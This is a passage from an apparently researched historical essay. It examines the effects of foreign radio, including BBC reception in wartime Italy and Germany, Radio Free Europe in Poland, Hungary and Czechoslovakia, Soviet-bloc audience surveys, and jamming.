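They also compared the BBC with the fascist state radio and the Allied radio, which broadcast from liberated cities. They considered both stations to be pure propaganda. They state in the introduction that neither had any observable effect, but their detailed estimates are small, positive and marginally significant. They warn that these signals varied too little for a strong test. The Allied station was also not purely propaganda, since its best-known programme, *Italia Combatte*, mostly gave news of the partisans, which could have helped them too.

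Municipalities with better BBC reception between 1943 and 1945 did not vote measurably differently in 1946, in Italy's first national election after the war. This is weak evidence against persuasion because the estimates are imprecise. For the Communists, who won 17 percent of the vote in the average municipality, they are compatible with anything from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of almost six for each extra decibel of signal strength. Listeners whom the BBC had turned against fascism could also have voted for any of several anti-fascist parties, including the Christian Democrats.

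If coded orders caused the violence, the effect of BBC reception should be concentrated where there were brigades to receive them, but it was only about 7 percent larger in municipalities where a brigade had ever been active. The maps of partisan activity are crude, and better reception in neighbouring municipalities also went with more violence, perhaps because partisans passed on what they had heard or because the Germans took revenge over a wide area. Even so, the result fits poorly with the idea that coded messages accounted for most of the effect.

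Good BBC reception raised violence less in municipalities where the Allies were bombing infrastructure under German control than it did elsewhere. Gagliarducci and colleagues attribute this to warnings that kept partisans away. Bombs that cut off the electricity would also have weakened the effect, because radios would have stopped working.

The study lacks data on which coded messages the BBC sent to which area. An ordinary bulletin about the Allied advance could have prompted attacks just as quickly, but the two kinds of broadcast gave listeners different shared knowledge. The brigade understood a coded phrase, while other listeners could infer only that somebody was about to act. A bulletin that the Allies were thirty miles away gave everyone listening the same news, and each could assume that many others in the valley had heard it too. Data on reprisals can't show whether a brigade was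 obeying an order or villagers had concluded that others were ready to join them. The study does support the claim that a foreign station can affect a guerrilla war within weeks. The V sign gave people a way to recognise other listeners but, unlike a coded message, no operation to carry out.

### Treason trials and bombing in Germany

Germans who resisted were opposing their own government during a war, and they had no partisan brigades to join. Adena and colleagues collected the cases of almost 2,000 people accused of treason in 1943 and 1944 before the People's Court, a special court whose judges the Nazis had picked. Some had plotted to kill Hitler in July 1944, but most were ordinary people who had made defeatist remarks, handed out leaflets or slowed down their work. The researchers matched the cases to 936 towns and cities and dated each by when the activity began, so that a rise in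 arrests would not be mistaken for a rise in resistance.

The study's main subject is bombing. Because the Allies chose their targets, the researchers looked for differences in bombing that had nothing to do with a town's politics. They first used the range of the American B-17 bomber, which was about 985 kilometres from its bases in eastern England. Towns just inside that limit received more bombs and had more new cases of resistance than towns just outside it. They then used the wind, since strong winds shortened the bombers' range and led crews to attack nearer targets. The researchers estimate that doubling the tonnage of bombs raised new cases by about 12 percent using the range method and 5 percent using the wind method.

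The evidence on radio is weaker. The BBC reached Germany from transmitters in south-east England, and a town's reception depended on its distance from them and the hills in between. Since neither changed, the researchers had to compare different towns. They controlled for distance from London, measures of poverty, votes in 1933 and the strength of German radio, but the towns could still differ in ways nobody recorded.

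In 1945 the Americans surveyed more than 3,700 people in 34 German cities. About half of those who answered a question about Allied radio said they had listened to it. Where predicted reception was better by one standard deviation, the share who had listened to the BBC was about a tenth higher, and people were also more likely to say that German sources had been biased.

The same improvement in reception was associated with only 0.32 percent more resistance. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a loose standard, and is not significant even at that level when the researchers leave out the 1933 votes. Because most towns had no cases, the researchers added one to each count before taking logarithms, so the 0.32 percent is a percentage of one plus the number of cases. This makes it hard to interpret, and it can't be compared directly with the Italian result.

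Radio seems to have mattered more where bombs were falling. Doubling the bombing raised new cases by 8.3 percent in towns with the best predicted reception and made almost no difference in towns with the worst. Adena and colleagues calculate that improving reception by one standard deviation had as much effect as a quarter more bombing. The interaction between reception and bombing is also significant only at the 10 percent level, so this figure is very uncertain. The paper first appeared in 2020, and the researchers revised it in 2021. In June 2026, IDEAS, an index of economics papers, listed only discussion-paper versions.

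Court records cover only the resistance that the authorities discovered. The court also treated defeatist remarks as crimes, including repeating a BBC report that Germany was losing. Better reception could therefore lead to more trials even if it made nobody more willing to act against the regime.

Adena and colleagues suggest that the combination of BBC broadcasts and bombing worked because it destroyed people's belief in victory. The BBC reported that Germany was losing, and the bombing confirmed it. In the 1945 survey, people who had started listening to the BBC earlier recalled concluding earlier that the war was lost. Adena and colleagues also suggest that Gagliarducci and colleagues may have found no such persuasion in Italy because few Italians had radios. Italy had about a million sets, compared with more than 16 million in Germany.

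Bombing also gave people knowledge that they knew their neighbours shared, whereas someone who secretly heard of a defeat on the BBC did not know who else had heard. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, had boasted early in the war that people could call him Meier if a single bomb fell on Berlin. Berliners later called the air raid sirens "Meier's trumpets", a joke that worked because everyone remembered the boast. In October 1943 the Gestapo reported that women in the bombed districts of Munich were openly saying that the war should end.

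Such talk may help explain why radio seems to have had more effect in bombed towns, but the study does not test this. Its survey covers what people listened to and believed, and its trial records cover what individuals did, so it has no measure of what people thought their neighbours believed. Adena and colleagues attribute the absence of a mass uprising after the bombing to the Gestapo's ruthlessness. Hearing neighbours grumble about the sirens was probably too weak a sign of support for people who risked execution by resisting.

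## Radio Free Europe in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia

By 1949 Communist parties loyal to Moscow controlled the press and radio in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The BBC and the Voice of America, the official US station, still broadcast to these countries. That year a group of Americans, many of them former intelligence officers, founded the National Committee for a Free Europe, which launched Radio Free Europe (RFE) in 1950. Granville (2004), in *Radio Free Europe's Impact on the Kremlin in the Hungarian Crisis*, counts among its founders and early leaders Allen Dulles, who became director of the CIA in 1953, and General Lucius Clay, who had commanded the American occupation forces in Germany. The committee looked private, but the CIA funded it until the early 1970s. The funding was secret until 1967. A sister station, Radio Liberty, broadcast to the Soviet Union, and the two merged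 in 1976 as RFE/RL.

While the Voice of America spoke for the United States, RFE tried to be the home radio that each country would have had if its press were free. Johnson (2006), in *Setting the Record Straight*, calls this a "surrogate" home service. Exiles wrote and read the programmes in Munich. The Hungarian service was on the air for most of the day, with hourly news, reports from 18 West European cities, reviews of the Western press, political commentary, and features on music, religion and sport.

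Each country had its own service, so RFE avoided the trouble Colonel Britton had when he tried to address all of Europe at once. The émigré directors decided what to broadcast. American managers issued written policy statements, called guidances, but did not approve scripts in advance. With each year abroad, the exiles knew a little less about life at home.

### A secret policeman on the air in Poland

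Lieutenant Colonel Józef Światło was deputy director of Department X of the Polish Ministry of Public Security, which looked for enemies inside the Communist party. He had arrested Władysław Gomułka, a former party leader, and Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński, the head of Poland's Catholic Church. On 5 December 1953, during a mission to Berlin, he slipped away from his superior, Anatol Fejgin, and gave himself up to the Americans. The CIA questioned him for about ten months. On 28 September 1954 the US government announced that it had granted him asylum, and RFE broadcast the first of his talks.

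RFE ran 141 episodes of Józef Światło's account, one a day until the end of 1954, according to an article from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance (Witowicz 2023, *Ucieczka Józefa Światło do Berlina Zachodniego*). Światło described how his colleagues tortured prisoners, invented evidence, forced confessions and staged trials, and how the party leaders quarrelled among themselves and obeyed Moscow. He revealed that Department X had secretly held Herman Field, an American who had come to Warsaw in 1949 to look for his missing brother, in its own prison for five years. Jan Józef Lipski, a Polish listener, recalled in a Web of Stories recording that Światło named the people who had carried out torture and murder. Balloons carried the same material into Poland in 40-page booklets.

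Światło had himself abused political prisoners, and Witowicz calls the decision to put him on air a moral challenge for RFE. The station seems to have decided that what he knew mattered more. He was worth hearing because he had taken part in what he described, and much of it confirmed what Poles already believed. He was less reliable about himself. He claimed that Jakub Berman, who supervised the security police for the party leadership, had sent him to Berlin to get rid of a former Communist named Wanda Brońska. Gluchowski, in *The Defection of Jozef Swiatlo and the Search for Jewish Scapegoats*, reports that Fejgin later told Polish investigators that the order had come to him, not Światło, and that the two men were only to look into Brońska's links with RFE. Fejgin was trying to save himself by then, so his account may be unreliable too.

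The ministry at first thought Światło had been kidnapped. It kept him on its payroll and paid his wife and children a pension, and dismissed him only on 30 September 1954, two days after the American announcement. Officials then denounced him as a provocateur. An internal bulletin complained that many ministry employees and their families had begun listening to enemy broadcasts and passing on what they heard. Officers who had worked near Światło could check parts of his story against their own memories, and they knew their colleagues could too.

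The evidence on ordinary listeners is thinner. In a top-secret report, the Polish Interior Ministry (1955) counted 391 letters that its officers had seized in January and February on their way to RFE's mailing addresses in western Europe. Of these, 230 were anonymous and hostile to the government, and 11 of the anonymous letters discussed Światło. One writer, who described himself as a railway worker from Łódź, said that the revelations were "on everyone's lips". He was an enthusiast and may have been wrong about everyone else, but he thought that other people knew what he knew, which is what an information monopoly is supposed to prevent. The ministry passed all the letters to units that were to identify the senders and act against them.

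The government abolished the Ministry of Public Security within three months of the first broadcast. Witowicz credits the scandal with starting the changes that led to this, but the order of events suggests that the radio played a smaller role.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1953 | Lavrenty Beria, the Soviet security chief, falls from power in Moscow |
| 5 December 1953 | Światło defects |
| 5 March 1954 | The ministry dismisses Józef Różański, its head of investigations |
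| 9 June 1954 | The ministry closes Department X |
| 28 September 1954 | RFE broadcasts Światło for the first time |
| 7 December 1954 | A decree replaces the ministry with two new bodies |
| 13 December 1954 | The government frees Gomułka |

Released prisoners had accused Różański of beating and insulting them, and the party had decided to investigate him before Światło defected. Światło contributed a good deal to the closing of Department X, but through his defection rather than his broadcasts, because his colleagues had to suspend their operations once he was in Western hands. The two bodies that replaced the ministry followed a Soviet model, so some reorganisation was likely in any case.

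Because the broadcasts made the scandal public, the leadership could no longer deal with it quietly. From November 1954 party members argued at almost every meeting about why Gomułka was still in prison without a trial, and Bierut, the party leader, had to release him. Gluchowski concludes that the radio raised tension inside the party more than historians had believed. It probably sped up and widened changes that had begun in Moscow after Stalin's death.

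RFE had no influence over whom the party blamed. Courts convicted Różański, Fejgin and the deputy minister Roman Romkowski, and all three were free by October 1964. Gluchowski argues that the party scapegoated Jewish officers for Stalinism, while more powerful men, including Poles and Russians, escaped responsibility.

### Hungary in 1956

On 23 October 1956 students in Budapest marched for reform, and the security police fired on the crowds. Soviet troops moved in, fighting spread, and Imre Nagy, a Communist reformer, became prime minister. Nagy accepted a multi-party system on 30 October and promised free elections and neutrality on 1 November. Three days later the Soviet army attacked again and crushed the revolution.

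Many people blamed RFE for the bloodbath. On 9 November a West German party newspaper held the station's "aggressive propaganda" largely responsible. Forty years later a *New York Times* editorial accused RFE of having carelessly suggested that Western soldiers might come if the rebels held out. If the critics are right, RFE encouraged people to risk their lives by promising help that no government intended to send.

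Johnson, who was a director of RFE long after 1956, has written the fullest defence of the station, and he states at the outset that he spent nearly half his career there. The scripts support his view that RFE did not start the uprising. Its 1951 policy handbook had warned against promising Western intervention, and guidance issued in March 1956 told staff that Western military action was unlikely. In the months before the revolution, the Hungarian service urged gradual reform. In early October, for example, its programmes called for independent judges and discussed a purge in the secret police. Even Granville, one of the station's sharpest critics, accepts that it did not cause the revolution. Johnson also claims that foreign media have never set off an uprising anywhere, but Hungarian scripts can't prove that.

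The station's record is much worse after 23 October. In December 1956 William Griffith, RFE's policy adviser in Munich, finished a review of 308 Hungarian programmes, about 70 percent of everything except the news. He gave 171 an A or a B and 56 a D or an F, and two of the most senior commentators averaged a D plus. He thought the bad programmes, which he described as overexcited and full of rhetoric, had overshadowed the good ones.

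Four programmes plainly broke the rules. Three, broadcast on 30 October, gave tactical military advice, and in one of them a freelance contributor explained how to make a Molotov cocktail. The fourth, broadcast on 4 November as the Soviet attack began, was a press review by an editor named Zoltán Thury. He quoted a prediction in the London *Observer* that the American government would come under irresistible pressure to send military help, then added in his own words that "a practical manifestation of Western sympathy is expected at any hour". Johnson agrees that RFE should never have broadcast the programme, but points out that it was one of more than 500 that month and that neither the reviews nor the station's critics have found another like it.

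He also insists that no programme appealed to Hungarians to go on fighting the Soviet army. That is true only in a narrow sense. A commentator declared on 6 November that "the fight continues", and others had claimed a week earlier that the Hungarian fighters were stronger than the Soviet army. Johnson concedes that listeners could easily have heard this as encouragement.

Three Hungarian-speaking CIA employees listened to tapes of RFE's broadcasts from 23 October to 4 November and found neither incitement nor a promise of military help, but the CIA funded the station. After a West German government review, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer rejected the claim that RFE had promised armed support but said listeners could have misunderstood some remarks. A committee of the Council of Europe also cleared the station. In its June 1957 report, the United Nations cleared RFE of provoking the uprising but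 thought it might have given the impression that help was on the way.

In a survey that RFE commissioned of a thousand Hungarian refugees in Austria, half thought American broadcasts had suggested that the United States was willing to fight for Hungary. A single press review on the morning of the Soviet attack can hardly account for this. Listeners sometimes could not tell which station they had found, so they may have blamed RFE for wilder statements by other stations. Radio Madrid, for example, announced that Western volunteers were gathering at the border. The Saturday Evening Post's *Russia Invades Nation, Blames U.S* (2022) repeats an old claim that Soviet transmitters impersonated RFE and promised armed help. That claim goes back to monitoring by the American stations, which had good reason to shift the blame.

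Johnson's own explanation is more troubling for the station because it involves the good programmes. On 29 October RFE reported a large demonstration in New York and another in Cleveland, where five thousand people called for help for Hungary. It also reported on food, blood and medicine from Dublin, Finland and West Berlin. These reports were accurate, but a Hungarian who heard them learned that the whole Western world was on her side and concluded that the West would not let the Russians win. If she thought an army was coming, she needed less courage to fight. Since the whole country could hear the same reports, she could also expect her neighbours to be encouraged by them.

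Some refugees thought RFE should have told Hungarians that the West would send only food and medicine. Johnson replies that the station could not speak for Washington, and could have broadcast such a message only if Western leaders had made it public. His own evidence weakens this reply. Maurice Latey of the BBC told listeners, in Hungarian as well as English, that Britain could not join the battle because that would mean a world war. On 9 November Jan Nowak, the director of RFE's Polish service, told Poles that the United States was too far away to protect them from a Soviet attack. RFE's Hungarian editors knew from the March guidance that rescue was unlikely, and they could have explained why. An explanation might not have saved many lives. One former fighter told Johnson that he and his friends were in the streets and had no time to listen to the radio.

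RFE's treatment of Nagy is a separate dispute. Under the guidances, broadcasters were supposed to avoid supporting or attacking individual politicians, but many Hungarian commentaries abused him personally. The exiles wrongly believed that he had called in the Soviet troops, and with the telephone lines cut they had little means of checking. Granville argues that these attacks probably contributed to the second Soviet invasion. On her account, the broadcasters called Nagy a traitor, Hungarians demonstrated against him, Soviet envoys reported the demonstrations to Moscow, and the Soviet leaders decided that he had lost control. She admits that she has no "smoking gun", and the surviving notes from the Soviet leadership's secret meetings do not record such reasoning. Johnson answers that Moscow had its own diplomats, generals and spies in Budapest, who could see that Hungary was leaving the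 Soviet alliance. Independent radio stations inside Hungary were also criticising Nagy in late October, so his unpopularity did not depend on RFE.

Those local stations made RFE useful, which arguments about incitement tend to obscure. Insurgents had taken over provincial transmitters, most of them weak. With the explicit approval of the American government, RFE set up a unit in Vienna to listen to them and read out their reports on its own stronger signal. When students in the northern town of Miskolc issued demands on 26 October, people elsewhere in Hungary could hear them on RFE's broadcasts from Munich and learn that other towns wanted the same things. Colonel Britton had relied on letters for this, but RFE could use the towns' own broadcasts on the same day.

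The station's failures came from its loose structure as much as from its politics. The Hungarian director was ill and had lost touch with his staff, and his senior editors wrote the worst programmes. Only one of the American managers in Munich spoke Hungarian, so the others did not know what the service was broadcasting. RFE's New York office objected on 2 November to the attacks on Nagy, after a Yugoslav official had complained to American diplomats. The Polish service had the same rules and owners, but reviewers praised its restraint. After riots in Poznań that June, Nowak had appealed for calm and warned that violence would help the Stalinists. But Poland still had a government that could bargain with Moscow, while Hungary was at war by late October.

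In early 1957 RFE replaced the Hungarian director and dismissed thirteen people, including Thury. It decided that its broadcasters should tell people what they needed to know and let them decide what to do. When Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia in 1968, RFE did not even report the occasional local calls for violent resistance. Radio Prague attributes this caution partly to the memory of Hungary and partly to the wish to give Soviet propaganda no pretext.

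### A false death in Prague

On 17 November 1989, about 50,000 people in Prague attended an authorised rally for Jan Opletal, a student killed by the Nazis fifty years before. It turned into a demonstration against the government, and riot police beat the marchers on Národní Street. Nobody died, but official sources counted 17 injured. The Independent, whose correspondent the police beat unconscious, reported about 500.

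The next day a 22-year-old woman named Drahomíra Dražská told people that the police had killed a friend of hers, a mathematics student named Martin Šmíd. Dissidents recorded her account and debated whether to use it. In Memory of Nations' *Miroslava Tupá*, a witness recalls that one of them asked her about Dražská that day, "Do you believe her?" The dissidents decided that they did. Petr Uhl, who ran an underground news agency, recorded an announcement that the death had been "confirmed" that evening. Příběhy našich sousedů's *Martin Šmíd*, a Czech documentary script, includes a transcript. Uhl passed the story to Reuters, RFE, the Voice of America and the BBC.

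According to RFE/RL's *Unraveling The Šmid Death Story*, by Johnson and three colleagues, the station required two sources for news of this kind, and its Czechoslovak service was suspicious of a student's death that fell so neatly on the Opletal anniversary. The service held the story while its staff telephoned around Prague, then broadcast it on 18 November after finding a second source, which Johnson does not identify. By then the rumour was circulating in the city, and a second person who had heard it from Dražská or Uhl would not have been independent confirmation. The two-source rule works only if a newsroom can trace where each source got the story, which is hard to do by telephone from Munich in a few hours.

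Nobody has fully explained why Dražská told the story of Šmíd's death. ÚSTR's *Martin Šmíd*, a teaching text from the Czech institute that studies the Communist period, suggests that Ludvík Zifčák, a secret policeman who lay on the ground pretending to be unconscious, may have misled her. He seems to have pretended on his own initiative. In *Zemi otočila má lež o mrtvém Šmídovi* (Drchal 2009), Dražská said twenty years later that she had made up the death by herself. A commission that President Václav Havel set up after the revolution found no conclusive evidence and blamed "unbalanced individuals".

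It is easier to see why people believed her. Many of them had been on Národní Street or knew someone who had, and after such a beating a death seemed likely. Some had seen a young man lying motionless before an ambulance took him away. Uhl had a good record, and RFE had a reputation that the state media lacked. One woman's account seemed confirmed once Uhl announced it, and RFE then broadcast it back to Prague as world news. A listener who heard it from RFE and then from the BBC might think they were independent sources, though both had got it from Uhl.

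The story also suited the moment because students seemed innocent to people who distrusted dissidents, as the film director Natasha Dudinski told Expatica, a news site for foreigners in Europe. By Sunday, 19 November, everyone was talking about the dead student. A crowd chanted his name together with that of Jan Palach, the student who had burned himself to death in 1969 after the Soviet invasion. Like the chalked V, the chant showed people in the street that others had heard the news and were angry about it.

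The government correctly denied the report. According to Cold War Vignettes (2021), there were two Martin Šmíds at the faculty, one of whom had been at the demonstration, and Czechoslovak Television interviewed both. A spokesman accused Western agencies of deliberately manipulating people's minds, and the police arrested Uhl. The protests continued, and the Center for History and New Media, introducing an American embassy cable from that week, notes that the outrage outlasted the rumour. Some people probably did not believe the denial because state television had lied to them for decades. Others may no longer have cared whether Šmíd was alive, since the police really had beaten hundreds of people.

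That makes the effect of the false report hard to judge. Michael Nelson, a Reuters journalist who wrote a history of Western broadcasting, believed that it "started a sequence of events" that brought down the government. *Celebrating Revolution With Roots in a Rumor* (History News Network, 2009) reports that Jan Urban, a dissident who helped to spread the story in good faith, told an interviewer it had helped to wake the nation from its apathy. Yet RFE's researchers noted on 18 November that students and actors protesting against the police violence were already calling for a week's boycott of classes and theatres and a general strike on the 27th. The Berlin Wall had also opened eight days before the rally. Historians cannot separate these causes by comparing towns, as economists did using sunspots in wartime Italy, because the whole country heard the report at once. The false report of a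 death probably brought more people out sooner, in a country that already had reason to protest.

RFE/RL's account defends the broadcast as sound journalism that inadvertently went wrong. The station did check the story, and other broadcasters carried it too. But Uhl and RFE could mislead so many people only because they had earned so much trust. The mistake did them little harm in November 1989, because within weeks the Communists had lost control of the government. If they had kept it, they could have exploited the mistake by putting Martin Šmíd, who was alive, on television again whenever RFE reported a real death.

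## Audiences and jamming in the Soviet bloc

A crowd in Prague is poor evidence of how many people listened to a foreign station in an ordinary week. The stations wanted audience figures but could not send interviewers into the countries they broadcast to. According to R. Eugene Parta's *Measuring the Audience to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (2007), the Soviet authorities would have regarded a listener survey as almost espionage. Parta directed Radio Liberty's audience research from 1981, and most of the published figures come from his unit, which instead questioned Soviet citizens who were travelling abroad.

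### Interviews in disguise

Radio Liberty first surveyed Soviet travellers on a large scale at the 1958 Brussels World Fair, where its staff contacted more than 300 Soviet visitors and found 65 who listened to the station. From 1970 it hired independent survey institutes to do the interviews. Most Soviet travellers moved in supervised groups, and officials had apparently briefed many of them on how to deal with strangers in the West, so a questionnaire would have frightened them. Parta's *SAAOR Survey Methodology* (2007) describes how the interviewer instead started a general conversation about the media and filled in the form as soon as the traveller had gone. Interviewers did not know that any one station had a special interest in the answers. By the mid-1980s travellers were relaxed enough for interviewers to use the questionnaire openly. Radio Liberty's research unit collected more than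 50,000 interviews between 1972 and 1990.

Interviewers worked from memory and could get answers wrong, and the travellers had not agreed to take part in a survey. The institutes made spot checks to confirm that interviews had taken place. The unit compared data from different cities and discarded any that did not agree statistically with the rest. This kept out sloppy or invented interviews, but it also made the remaining data look more consistent than the answers were.

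Travellers were more often male, urban, educated and middle-aged than Soviet citizens in general, and about a quarter belonged to the Communist party, compared with 9 percent of adults. To correct for this, the unit used a computer model that Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues had developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

A simplified example shows how the correction works. Suppose a sample of 100 travellers includes 80 educated city dwellers, 32 of whom listen to Western radio, and 20 others, 2 of whom listen. In this sample, 34 percent listen. But if educated city dwellers make up only a quarter of the population, the researchers should give their 40 percent listening rate a weight of one-quarter and the others' 10 percent rate a weight of three-quarters. The corrected estimate is 17.5 percent.

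The example also shows where the method is weak. The 20 travellers in the second group stand for three-quarters of the country, so misrecording one of them moves the estimate by almost 4 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 points for one of the 80. Parta's *The MIT Mass Media Computer Simulation Methodology* (2007) explains that the researchers judged reliability in much this way, by asking how far one misclassified person would shift the result. They had most confidence in their figures for educated, middle-aged men in cities and least in those for old women in villages.

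The model divided the population into 240 groups by age, education, sex, region and whether people lived in a town or a village. Many groups contained few travellers or none, so the model estimated their listening from broader totals. For example, it could estimate the listening rate for educated Ukrainians from the rates for all educated people and for everyone in Ukraine.

Officials had screened the travellers for loyalty, and no model could correct for this. The travellers may have listened less than their neighbours or been less willing to admit it, which would make the estimates too low. But Parta thinks they were also more interested in politics than the average citizen, which would have the opposite effect.

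### How many listened

*Under the Radar*, Parta's 2022 history of the research, estimates that after the 1950s about a third of urban adults in the Soviet Union and about half of all adults in Eastern Europe listened to Western radio, but does not specify how often. Parta (2007) estimates that around 25 percent of Soviet adults listened each week between 1978 and 1990. For 1989, he puts the audience at more than 50 million people a week and about 25 million on an average day.

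The East European figure comes from a separate and larger set of surveys covering Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Bulgaria. Johnson (2017), in *To Monitor and be Monitored*, counts 100,000 interviews with travellers from the region between 1960 and 1990. An institute in Vienna conducted the most. East European travellers were easier to interview than Soviet travellers and more representative of the people at home. RFE/RL's *Radio Free Europe's Audience Reach Behind the Iron Curtain* charts the weekly audience in each of the five countries from 1963 to 1989.

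### Checking the figures

Some Communist governments also secretly measured the audience for Western radio. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Institute of Sociology of the Soviet Academy of Sciences questioned 6,365 people in six major cities. Parta's *Comparison of SAAOR Findings with Data from the Archives* (2007) reports that 27 percent of them listened to Western radio at least once a week. His own unit estimated about 25 percent for those years.

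The two figures don't match exactly, because the Soviet survey covered only cities while Parta's figure was for the whole country. City people listened more than villagers, so his estimate for cities alone must have been higher, probably nearer 30 percent. The resulting gap is small, and some people would have hidden their listening from a Soviet interviewer.

The two surveys differed more on occasional listeners. The Soviet sociologists found that another 35 percent of city dwellers tuned in less than once a week, for a total of 62 percent. Parta's unit put the share who listened at some point in 1980 at 34 percent. The Soviet sociologists could question ordinary teenagers, who rarely got permission to travel and often listened for the music.

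After 1989 researchers could also compare the surveys of East European travellers with confidential polls from the Communist years and with new polls that asked people about their past listening. Johnson concludes that both kinds of poll largely confirmed the surveys. But he was a senior RFE official, and Parta is the main judge of his own unit's work. Radio Liberty also had a stake in the results. Parta writes that the station survived several attacks from US officials and members of Congress because his unit could show that the station had a serious audience.

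The unit had some protection against the temptation to inflate its audience estimates. The Voice of America and the BBC relied on the same data, and until 1988 the estimates showed the Voice of America, not Radio Liberty, with the largest audience. Even so, the comparisons with surveys inside the Soviet Union in Parta's *Data Validation* (2007) show a pattern that he says little about.

| Share who listened | Radio Liberty's unit | Surveys inside the Soviet Union |
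|---|---|---|
| Any Western station, past year | 29% (1990) | 30% and 33% (1990) |
| Radio Liberty, past year | 19% (1990) | 13% and 14% (1990) |
| Any Western station weekly, Baltic republics | 29% (1989) | 30% (1990) |
| RFE/RL weekly, Baltic republics | 19% (1989) | 14% (1990) |
| Radio Liberty, Leningrad | 24% (1989) | 20% (1991) |

The unit's figures for Western radio overall agree closely with the others, but its figures for its own station, Radio Liberty, are four to six points higher. The surveys differ in date and in the places they covered, so they are not strictly comparable. Parta was also concerned that people would hesitate to tell interviewers who had previously worked for the government that they listened to Radio Liberty, which the Soviet press had vilified. Either could explain the gap, but the estimates of the total audience are more reliable than those of Radio Liberty's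 share.

### How jamming worked

The Soviet government began jamming the Voice of America in February 1948 and the BBC two months later. It stopped jamming both in 1963, when relations with the West improved, and started again in August 1968, when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. It jammed Radio Liberty without pause from the station's first day in March 1953 until November 1988.

Western broadcasts reached the Soviet Union as sky waves, which bounce off the ionosphere. Jamming signals can travel the same way, so a powerful transmitter a thousand miles away can spread noise over a whole region. But short waves bounce only where the sun has charged the ionosphere strongly enough. Towards dusk, the layer above a jammer in the east may already be too weak to return its signal while the layer further west still carries the broadcast. Listeners could then hear the station clearly for a while,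 an effect engineers call twilight immunity.

The Soviet authorities added ground-wave jammers for the cities. These were nearby transmitters whose signals spread along the earth's surface. NeMoskva (2026), a Russian news site, describes unremarkable buildings in quiet districts, marked with signs such as "Radio Engineering Communications Center". Since the 1950s people had called the noise "NKVD jazz", after Stalin's secret police. Popular Electronics' *Russian Jamming* (1959) compared the noise to a buzz saw.

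A nearby jammer needs little power to drown out a broadcast from a thousand miles away, but its signal fades quickly. According to Antentop's *Radio Jamming in the Soviet Union* (2006), an article in an amateur radio magazine, local jammers had a useful range of about 30 kilometres, and 81 cities had them in 1986. A circle of that radius covers about 2,800 square kilometres, so 81 of them cover roughly 1 percent of the Soviet Union. That area included the biggest cities, where most of the likely audience lived. People escaped the jamming by listening at their dachas, or country cottages.

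Broadcasters could also transmit the same programme on many frequencies at once. Jammers then had to block every frequency in every city, because a listener needed only one clear signal. If jamming blocked each frequency 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, a listener who tried ten frequencies would find at least one clear about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In practice, frequencies were not blocked independently, so the true chance was probably lower.

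Soviet factories limited this trick by making radios that generally could not receive the shortest shortwave bands. Listeners commonly had their sets altered to receive the 16- and 19-metre bands, where reception was often better (Parta 2007).

Covering so many frequencies was expensive. Each local station had 10 to 20 transmitters, so one station in each of the 81 cities would have needed 810 to 1,620, in addition to the large sky-wave jammers. Parta follows the historian Michael Nelson in saying that jamming cost considerably more than the broadcasts. AIB (2020), the trade association for international broadcasters, repeats the claim but calls it a theory.

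The authorities put more effort into jamming some stations than others. They used special transmitters to broadcast noise around the clock over Radio Liberty and the Israeli, Albanian and Chinese stations. Over the BBC, the Voice of America and the West German station Deutsche Welle, they usually transmitted Mayak, a Soviet music station, which was less effective.

### What jamming did to the audience

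From 1973 to 1980 the Soviet government did not jam the BBC, the Voice of America or Deutsche Welle, but it continued to jam Radio Liberty. Comparing the stations' audiences gives a rough test of what jamming achieved. The figures, from Parta's *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (2007), show the share of Soviet adults each station reached in an average week.

| | 1970–72 | 1973–74 | 1975–76 | 1977–78 | 1979–80 |
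|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stations jammed | All four | Radio Liberty only | Radio Liberty only | Radio Liberty only | Radio Liberty only |
| Voice of America | 23% | 19% | 19% | 15% | 15% |
| BBC | 5% | 11% | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| Radio Liberty | 11% | 9% | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| Deutsche Welle | – | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

When jamming of the BBC stopped, its audience doubled and overtook Radio Liberty's. The Voice of America lost listeners at the same time, although its jamming had also stopped. Parta treats the 1970–72 estimates as approximations because they rest on only about 2,000 interviews and cruder methods, so part of the BBC's increase may be an error. In the later columns, Radio Liberty trails the Voice of America by 8 to 13 points, partly because the Voice of America offered more entertainment. Still, 4 to 9 percent of adults heard Radio Liberty every week despite constant jamming.

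A better test is to compare the same stations before and after the jamming changed. Jamming of the BBC and the Voice of America resumed in August 1980, according to a study by Parta's unit, though Parta elsewhere gives 1981. In the study, 51 percent of listeners said they now tuned in less often, and they also listened for shorter periods. By 1984 the number of people reached each week had recovered, but they still heard less. Weekly reach therefore understates the damage from jamming, since a person who catches ten minutes of news on Sunday counts as much as one who listens every night.

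In 1980 about 8 percent of adults listened on an average day and 25 percent in an average week, so weekly listeners tuned in on about 2.2 days a week on average (8 × 7 ÷ 25). In 1989, with no jamming, the weekly figure was still about 25 percent but the daily figure was 12 percent, so the average rose to about 3.4 days.

Jamming of Radio Liberty ended on 22 November 1988. The station's weekly audience rose from 10 percent of adults in 1988 to almost 17 percent in the second half of 1989, overtaking that of the Voice of America. The rise was steepest in Moscow and Leningrad, where jamming had been heaviest, and in the Baltic republics, where nationalist feeling was strong. It was smaller in Ukraine and Central Asia. Since 1989 was a year of upheaval throughout the Soviet Union, this regional pattern is better evidence of the effect of jamming than the national rise. Total listening to Western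 radio grew only slightly because most of Radio Liberty's new listeners came from other Western stations, so jamming had mainly moved people from one foreign station to another.

Livelier Soviet media seem to have reduced the Western stations' audience more than jamming did. Between 1985 and 1986 their combined weekly audience fell from 25.6 to 18.9 percent, although jamming had not changed. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and the censors were beginning to allow Soviet journalists more freedom. Parta suggests that the leadership may have felt safe ending most jamming in 1987 if its secret polls showed the same fall. The audience then recovered. Soviet citizens told interviewers that they now had plenty of information but wanted help making sense of it.

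### Who listened and whether they talked

The typical listener was a man between 30 and 50 who lived in a city and had at least a secondary education. Listening was highest in Moscow, Leningrad, the Baltic republics and the Caucasus, and lowest in Central Asia, Moldavia and provincial Russia. Reception of Radio Liberty was usually better in the countryside, but its audience was mostly urban. Education mattered more than a clear signal, and educated people were also more likely to own a radio that could pick up a station through the noise.

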